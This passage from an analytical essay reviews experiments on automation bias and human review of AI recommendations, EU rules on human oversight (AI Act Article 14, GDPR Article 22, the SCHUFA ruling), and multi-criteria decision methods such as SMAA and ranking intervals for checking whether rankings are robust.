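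People can be as accurate with a recommendation as without one and still make different mistakes. In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One of these got only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence for and against a theme, a design Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

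The researchers measured how well people could tell real themes from false ones, and separately how much evidence they wanted before saying yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts and F the share of false themes that they accept. If Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A cautious person who accepts 69 percent of real themes and 16 percent of false ones has a threshold of 0.25. A less cautious person who accepts 84 percent of real themes and 31 percent of false ones has a threshold of −0.25. Both have an ability of about 1.5, and if half the themes are real, both are right 76.5 percent of the time. Measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish them, even though the second person would accept almost twice as many false themes.

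Overall accuracy in the experiment didn't differ significantly between the groups. But the groups that got a recommendation had lower thresholds than people working alone, by 0.19 with the recommendation by itself, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold was 0.09 lower, which could easily be chance. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling themes apart but had no effect on their threshold.

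The two main designs, a recommendation alone and evidence alone, produced thresholds only 0.10 apart, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the contrast between them is weak. There is stronger support for the finding that explanations lower the threshold, which is awkward because organisations often add explanations to help reviewers find errors. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

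More time doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave each of 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants made a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75 percent of the questions correctly.

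Participants' confidence in the model's answer grew after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong, although it grew less in those cases. This also happened among the later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Half of all participants also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, as those who had it answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for the others.

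Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent. Hard questions and easily found misleading evidence may be part of the explanation.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model that was right on three of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the answer the model favoured and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The model alone would have scored 75 percent.

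Participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations despite the model's initial mistake. In 40 of these, they had led the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. These methods work for factual claims because a false claim often conflicts with the model's other answers. A wrong weight creates no such conflict, since the sums behind B's lead are correct whether a building point should count for 20,000 residents or 10,000.

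### Bias in hiring recommendations

A hiring experiment comes closer to testing a wrong weight. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied how biased recommendations from language models change people's choices of job candidates. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI assistance, but when the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

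The biased AI in effect gave weight to a criterion that should have had none. A recruiter may not notice this from a single recommendation, because there is little reason to object when one good candidate is ranked above another. The pattern shows only across many decisions, and a recruiter who handles a few vacancies a year may never see enough of them.

The 90 percent figure is the highest rate in the experiment, not a typical one. It also doesn't show whether people failed to notice the bias or noticed it and went along with it. But their equal choices without AI suggest that they didn't already have the preference they acted on. Bias also occurs outside artificial recommendations. *BiasLab* also cites an audit of real language models screening résumés, in which the models favoured names associated with White people in 85 percent of cases.

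### Reviewers who resist bad scores

People sometimes do much better in their own jobs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones need investigation. A software tool gave them a risk score for each call. Because of a glitch, the tool miscalculated some information about families' past contact with child welfare services and displayed wrong scores. The workers did use the tool, since their decisions changed after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong.

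This is good evidence that reviewers can be a safeguard, and it comes from actual decisions instead of an online task. It also suggests that reviewers need something to check a score against. Workers could see that a score didn't fit the case because the data system still held the correct information about each family. With a bad weight, the records would also be correct, but workers would notice the problem only if they had their own view of how much each fact should count. Experienced call workers probably do, but the glitch affected the inputs, so it didn't test whether they would use that view to challenge a weight.

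The wider literature also suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias in their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found evidence of the bias in nine studies but not in four others, all of which gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine paid crowd workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had people with relevant training do tasks unrelated to their jobs.

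This may explain why knowledge didn't protect participants in Benk and Miller's experiment, where the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles. However, 13 studies is a small number, and they differed in other ways. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a text or an image. Expertise can also fade as people use the tool. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it.

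Ziadeh and Knoche add that people often rely more on AI when a case has no obvious answer and the data conflict. The choice between A and B meets both conditions.

Training might make a difference too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

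On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to be out of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

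Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI may explain their caution, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. In a choice between two answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, so many members of the public had little basis for sticking with their own answers. The statistical adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that difference.

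Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as the public, who rejected it in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

### Errors of fact and errors of aggregation

Nearly all the errors in these experiments can be checked by looking up a fact, such as the emissions in a table or the type of an aircraft. In an aggregation error, the facts are all correct but the scaling, the weights or the rule for combining them is wrong. None of these studies tests how many reviewers object when the facts are correct but the score trades one value against another at a rate they would reject on reflection. The hiring experiment comes closest, but an unwanted preference for one racial group is easier to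 recognise as wrong, once pointed out, than a weight of 0.5 that should be 0.6.

Researchers may avoid such tests because the answers are hard to mark. Even with factual questions, the choice of standard can change the result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent when their answers were checked against the labels in the public database that supplied the images. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images and found 23 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

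The AI had learned from labels in the same database. If the labels tended to miss mild disease, the AI would probably miss it too, and students would get credit for agreeing with its mistake and lose marks for spotting the disease. It isn't certain that the labels were worse than the new grades, because the three graders often disagreed with one another. But an authority that judged its reviewers against past approvals would create the same problem, because a reviewer who had found a bad weight would look less reliable than those who accepted the usual order.

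Decision analysis provides indirect evidence on whether people notice faulty aggregation. Participants in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment were about equally satisfied with methods that often gave different results. They were judging their own career options by their own values, so they were better placed to spot a bad ranking than someone reviewing a list for an institution. But the ranking in Marttunen and colleagues' review that put the most expensive option first did surprise two stakeholders. People may well notice a ranking that is wildly out of line with their values but miss one that swaps two good options such as A and B, since few reviewers would be surprised to see either in first place.

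To test this directly, researchers could ask people how many residents a building point is worth, then show some of them a ranking that fits their answer and others a ranking that a change of scale has reversed. If people objected equally often to both, their approval would not be evidence that a score is faithful. Researchers would compare each ranking with the person's own answer, so they would not need to know the true value of a building point. Since people's answers shift from day to day, the reversed rankings would have to conflict with them by a wide margin.

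### What European law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act depends heavily on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A tool that ranks sites for a clinic would probably not count as high-risk.

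Under the article, the person in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules rarely address whether people can realistically do all this for every decision.

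The duty to enable correct interpretation could be the most demanding one for rankings. A reviewer can hardly interpret a total of 0.75 without knowing the rate of exchange that produced it, so there is a reasonable case that providers should disclose it. But Article 14 doesn't mention weights or the effect of adding an option. A provider might argue that a warning about automation bias and an override button are enough, but neither would help a reviewer discover that the order depends on site D.

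The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations that rely on the article should check which date now applies to their system.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions made without real human judgment. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

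In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered how this right applies to credit scores (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

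The Court ruled that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender usually couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

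The ruling doesn't define how strong the reliance must be, and it concerns decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't cover the choice of a clinic site. It also doesn't require a score's weights to match anyone's values. But it weakens a reviewer's signature as a defence. If a lender cited its staff's agreement with 99 percent of scores as proof that the scores are good, an applicant could use the same figure as evidence that the score had made the decision.

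## How a ranking can be tested and shown so that reviewers can check it

A reviewer's approval would mean more if the reviewer knew what could have changed the order of the options. The team that produces a ranking can learn much of this before the review by first setting the scales and keeping them fixed, then changing the list of options, and then changing the weights. This order helps because the effects of changing the weights are hard to interpret if the scales can change too.

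### Fixing the scales first

Site D could reverse the clinic ranking only because the authority scored building condition on a scale that ran from the worst building on the list to the best. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, recommends basing the ends of each scale on the decision maker's experience instead. For example, a car buyer names a terrible price, which scores 0, and an excellent one, which scores 10.

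Monat tried this with 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who compared three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, cost $100 less than a Saturn and was no better on anything else. When people used their own scales and rated how important each criterion was in general, nobody's scores put the Cavalier above the Saturn. When they used swing weighting and scales that ran from the worst of the three cars to the best, 14 percent of them had scores that put the Cavalier ahead. Those whose results differed between the two methods had typically given the $200 price range a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the rest, probably because they were thinking about how important price is in general.

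The gap between the methods was larger in a similar test with televisions, and there was hardly any gap with guitars. Monat deliberately chose products with almost identical prices, which is where scales based on the shortlist do worst. He also changed both the weighting method and the scale, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from the scale alone.

Fixed scales prevent a new option from changing the trade-off, but the trade-off can still be wrong because it depends on where each scale starts and ends. The prices that Monat's participants considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight on price meant something different for each of them. If the clinic authority weights building condition and reach equally, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100,000 residents, one point of building condition is worth 10,000 residents and A leads. If the reach scale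 goes up to 200,000, a point is worth 20,000 residents and B leads.

The authority also needs a rule for options that fall outside its scales. Monat mentions a team that gave 0 to a "neutral" performance and 100 to a "good" one, and let scores go below 0 or above 100. Under the same rule, on a reach scale from 0 to 100,000, a site that served 160,000 people would score 1.6, and every other site would keep its score.

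### Changing the list of options

Next, the team can remove each option in turn, copy each one, and add some invented ones. After each change, it reruns the ranking and notes which pairs of the original options have changed order.

Different kinds of change expose different faults. Adding a copy of site B has no effect under min-max scaling, because the best and worst figures stay the same, but a copy was enough to reverse the ranking in the AHP example. A team that tested its clinic ranking only with copies would therefore miss the fault that site D exposes. The invented options should include one that is worse than every existing option on some criterion and one that is better, since the ideal mode of AHP goes wrong only with the better one. They should also be more extreme than those in the published audit of rank reversal, which made only modest changes.

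Methods that consider many weights at once need this test too. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Hamel and Kostner, 2024) ranks each option by how many others it matches or beats under the weights that suit it least. Sites A and B each beat only C under their worst weights, so they tie. Suppose someone nominates a new site that would serve 60,000 people from a building that scores 1. A beats the new site on both criteria, but B would serve fewer people than the new site. Under their worst weights, A now beats two sites and B still beats one. A moves ahead of B because the list now includes another weak site that resembles A.

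Hamel and Kostner consider such reversals useful because they show that an option may rank high only because it is compared with many weak options. They suggest removing every option that the top-ranked one dominates, then ranking the rest again. In the clinic example, this removes C and the new site, and A and B tie again.

If a language model does the ranking, the team should first rerun the unchanged list several times. Otherwise, the team could attribute a change to an added option when the ranking would have changed anyway. A ranking can pass all these tests even if it uses the wrong exchange rate between values, as long as that rate stays the same.

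### Varying the weights

People are often unsure of their trade-offs. In *Lectio Praecursoria*, the opening lecture of his thesis defence, Punkka (2013) describes a skier who would pay 5 to 15 euros extra a night to stay beside the lift instead of 500 metres away. Asked for one number, the skier says 10, and never learns whether 8 or 14 would have led to a different choice of hotel.

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which works out which weights would make each option win, instead of asking for weights and working out the winner. Software draws a set of weights at random, ranks the options, and repeats this thousands of times. If the facts are uncertain, it draws those at random as well. The share of draws in which an option ranks first is its first-rank acceptability. With 10,000 draws, the error in this share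 is usually within one percentage point.

The clinic example has only two criteria, so it needs no simulation. B leads whenever reach has less than 4/7 of the weight, so if all weights are equally likely, B leads for 57 percent of them and A for 43 percent. But these shares depend on the scales.

| Scales | B leads | A leads |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max, sites A, B and C | 57% | 43% |
| Min-max, with site D added | 40% | 60% |
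| Fixed, reach from 0 to 100,000 | 40% | 60% |
| Fixed, reach from 0 to 200,000 | 57% | 43% |

Both fixed scales measure building condition from 0 to 10. Treating all weights as equally likely builds in an assumption about trade-offs that depends on the scale. In the first row, half of the weights make a building point worth more than 20,000 residents, while in the second row half make it worth more than 10,000. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, warns that a new option can shift the shares considerably when the best and worst figures set the scale. Punkka and Salo (2014), in *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*, show that a change of scale can also reverse the recommendations of many widely used rules for incomplete preferences, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

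The shares change less when site D is added if the authority limits the weights by stating a range of exchange rates. Suppose its members agree that a building point is worth between 12,000 and 25,000 residents. Under min-max scaling, B then leads for 70 percent of the remaining weights without D and 68 percent with it. If they agree on 16,000 to 30,000, B leads for all the remaining weights in both cases. Limiting the weights directly, such as to 0.4 to 0.6 for reach, would not help, because adding D changes the exchange rates those weights imply.

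Even on a fixed scale, adding a near-copy of an option can reduce how often that option ranks first. Suppose the authority adds a site like B that serves 3,000 more people but has a building that scores 0.1 lower. The min-max ranges stay the same, and B still beats A for 57 percent of weights. But B's share of first places falls to 40 percent, while the new site gets 18 percent and A gets 42 percent. A report that gave only first places would make A look like the favourite.

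*SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method to count how often each option takes each rank, which also helps someone looking for a compromise notice balanced options. Option R in the earlier example, with 0.45 on both criteria, never comes first under a weighted sum. But it comes second for 90 percent of weights, while the two extreme options each come last for 45 percent.

For each option, SMAA also calculates the average of the weights that put it first, which Tervonen describes as the preferences of a typical supporter. With the three original sites, B's typical supporter gives reach a weight of 0.29, and so treats one building point as worth 50,000 residents. A's typical supporter gives reach a weight of 0.79 and treats a point as worth about 5,500. Members of the authority may find it easier to say which of these imaginary supporters they resemble than to choose their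 own weights.

Tervonen's thesis applies the method to a realistic problem, working with the manufacturer KONE to plan a group of lifts for a tall building. KONE's simulator supplied uncertain performance figures, which the researchers modelled together because errors on one criterion tended to go with errors on another. The analysis reduced ten designs to four serious candidates, one of which was clearly the best compromise. *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* reports simulations which suggest that SMAA with limited information about preferences can come fairly close to the ranking that full information would give.

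But "full information" in those simulations meant a complete utility function of a kind the researchers had chosen. Varying the weights tests whether a ranking is sensitive to them, but it doesn't test whether the rule that combines the scores is right. If the authority would never accept a building that scores below 5, site A should be ruled out, but SMAA with a weighted sum would still rank it first for 43 percent of weights.

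### Comparing familiar options

The authority's members may find it easier to compare clinics they already know than to discuss weights. Robust ordinal regression starts from such comparisons and keeps every additive value function that agrees with them. The scores on each criterion can rise in any pattern, as long as better performance never lowers the score. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, use the method to produce two rankings. In the "strong" ranking, option a is at least as good as option b if

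U(a) − U(b) ≥ 0

for every value function U that the software has kept. In the "weak" ranking, one such function is enough. The software doesn't have to list the functions, because it can calculate the smallest and largest possible values of the difference directly.

In their example, the head of a farm equipment firm is hiring a sales manager. Fifteen candidates have scores for sales management, international experience and human qualities. Dominance alone eliminates nine. The head has attended only four interviews and has concluded, among other things, that Fourny is better than Fleichman. A third candidate, Calvet, beats Fourny on every criterion, so Calvet must also rank above Fleichman, although Fleichman has more international experience and the head has never compared the two.

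The clinic authority could settle its own choice in the same way. Suppose its members are sure that one of its clinics, which serves 40,000 people from a building that scores 6, is better than another, which serves 80,000 from a building that scores 5. Site B is at least as good as the first clinic on both criteria, and site A is no better than the second on either. B therefore ranks above A under every value function that fits this judgment, and adding site D to the list can't change that. If the members could say only that a clinic serving 50,000 people from a building that scores 8 is better than site A, either A or B could still rank higher.

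Sometimes no value function fits all the comparisons. The software then looks for the smallest set of statements whose removal would resolve the conflict. The cause may be a careless answer, but Greco and colleagues note that the person may instead have changeable preferences, a criterion in mind that isn't on the list, or values that don't fit an additive model. An authority that wants a late bus only if the clinic opens in the evenings has values of this last kind. The software would report a conflict, and withdrawing a statement to resolve it would discard a reasonable preference.

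### Weights from an order of importance

Surrogate weights require less information still. People put the criteria in order of importance, and a formula supplies the numbers. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, describes the rank order centroid, which averages all the weights that agree with the order. For n criteria, the criterion in position i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

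Other formulas spread the weight more evenly.

| Formula, three criteria | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, compared such formulas by simulating decision makers with known weights and counting how often each formula gave the same best option as the known weights. Sum reciprocal was the most reliable of the formulas that use only the order of the criteria. A version of it did better when people could also indicate how far apart the criteria were in importance.

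High success rates in these simulations offer limited reassurance. With three criteria and three options, giving all the weight to the top criterion still picked the right option 78 to 87 percent of the time, so many of the simulated choices must have been easy. The simulations also didn't include anyone who misunderstood what importance meant.

If the clinic authority ranks reach first, the rank order centroid method gives reach 0.75 of the weight and A wins. But B wins under one in seven of the weightings consistent with that order, which a single set of surrogate weights doesn't show. Adding D also changes what ranking reach first means. Without D, it means that a building point is worth less than 20,000 residents, and with D, less than 10,000.

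### Showing what the tests found

Punkka and Salo propose showing a ranking interval for each option instead of a single position. The interval gives the best and worst positions the option can reach under any value function that fits the stated preferences. With all four clinic sites and no limits on the weights, A and B can each come first or second, and C and D third or fourth. Unlike SMAA's shares, these intervals don't depend on how the authority scales the criteria. They are also practical for long lists. *Rank-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Multiattribute Value Models*, also by Punkka and Salo, describes a calculation that can handle hundreds of options and applies it to university rankings.

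Intervals can also mislead a reviewer who takes overlap for a tie. Suppose a new site is slightly worse than B on both criteria. Among A, B and the new site, B can come first or second and the new site second or third. Their intervals overlap, but B always ranks above the new site. A list of the pairs whose order is certain would prevent this misreading.

Reviewers also need to know why an interval is wide. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), on rankings of AI models, separates uncertainty about a model's average performance from variation in its rank across tasks. More data reduces the first but not necessarily the second. Similarly, a better survey could narrow an interval that is wide because the building scores are doubtful, but not one that is wide because the members disagree about how much buildings matter. If the scores are doubtful and the data can't separate two options, it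 is reasonable to show them as tied. But if the members disagree, "tied" would suggest that the choice hardly matters, when they may care about it a great deal.

Another possibility is to show only the undominated options, unordered and with their raw figures. That leaves a manageable two clinic sites, A and B, but the farm equipment firm would still have six candidates, and longer lists of criteria usually leave more. For the two clinic sites, the best display may be a single sentence that states the value judgment and leaves it to the reviewer: A is better if a building point is worth less than 15,000 residents, and B is better if it is worth more.

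There are good reasons to expect such displays to help, but little evidence that they do. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) argues that ignoring uncertainty in ranks can lead students to choose a school based on noise, but it does not test whether students who see intervals choose better. In an experiment in *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation* (2016), people ranked products using data that was sometimes uncertain. Their choices agreed with a reference order about 85 percent of the time when the data looked certain and 89 percent when it came with confidence intervals. They took about as long with either display.

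The researchers had expected the intervals to make little difference, because they were too narrow to cast much doubt on the order of the products. So the result suggests that intervals needn't confuse or delay people, but it doesn't suggest that they improve decisions. The intervals showed uncertainty about the products, not about their ranks or the values behind them. As for removing the ranking altogether, people in Benk and Miller's experiment who got evidence without a recommendation took much longer and were no more accurate.

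### What the checks cost

IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, an appraisal for people who weigh the benefits and risks of medicines, found that SMAA's results are simple to interpret but that using the method takes more mathematical and computing knowledge. Reviewers also have more to read and may still not get an answer. Punkka acknowledges that ranking intervals are not decision rules. He suggests starting with loose statements and asking for more precise ones only while the answer remains unclear. The clinic authority would then face no further questions once it had agreed that a building point is worth at least 16,000 residents.

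More analyses also give people more opportunities to pick the one they like. An official who favours site A could report first-place shares on a reach scale that ends at 100,000, while a colleague who favours B could end it at 200,000. Both could say they had tested every possible weight. The authority can make such selective reporting harder by writing down the scales, the tests and the range of acceptable exchange rates before it sees the sites, and publishing every result.

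Allocating a scarce good still requires a single order. A surgeon with one donated lung can't offer it to two patients whose ranking intervals overlap, so the organisation must either settle the weights in advance or adopt a tie-break, such as waiting time or a lottery. Choosing a tie-break is also a value judgment, and if many patients count as tied, the tie-break will determine who gets most of the organs.
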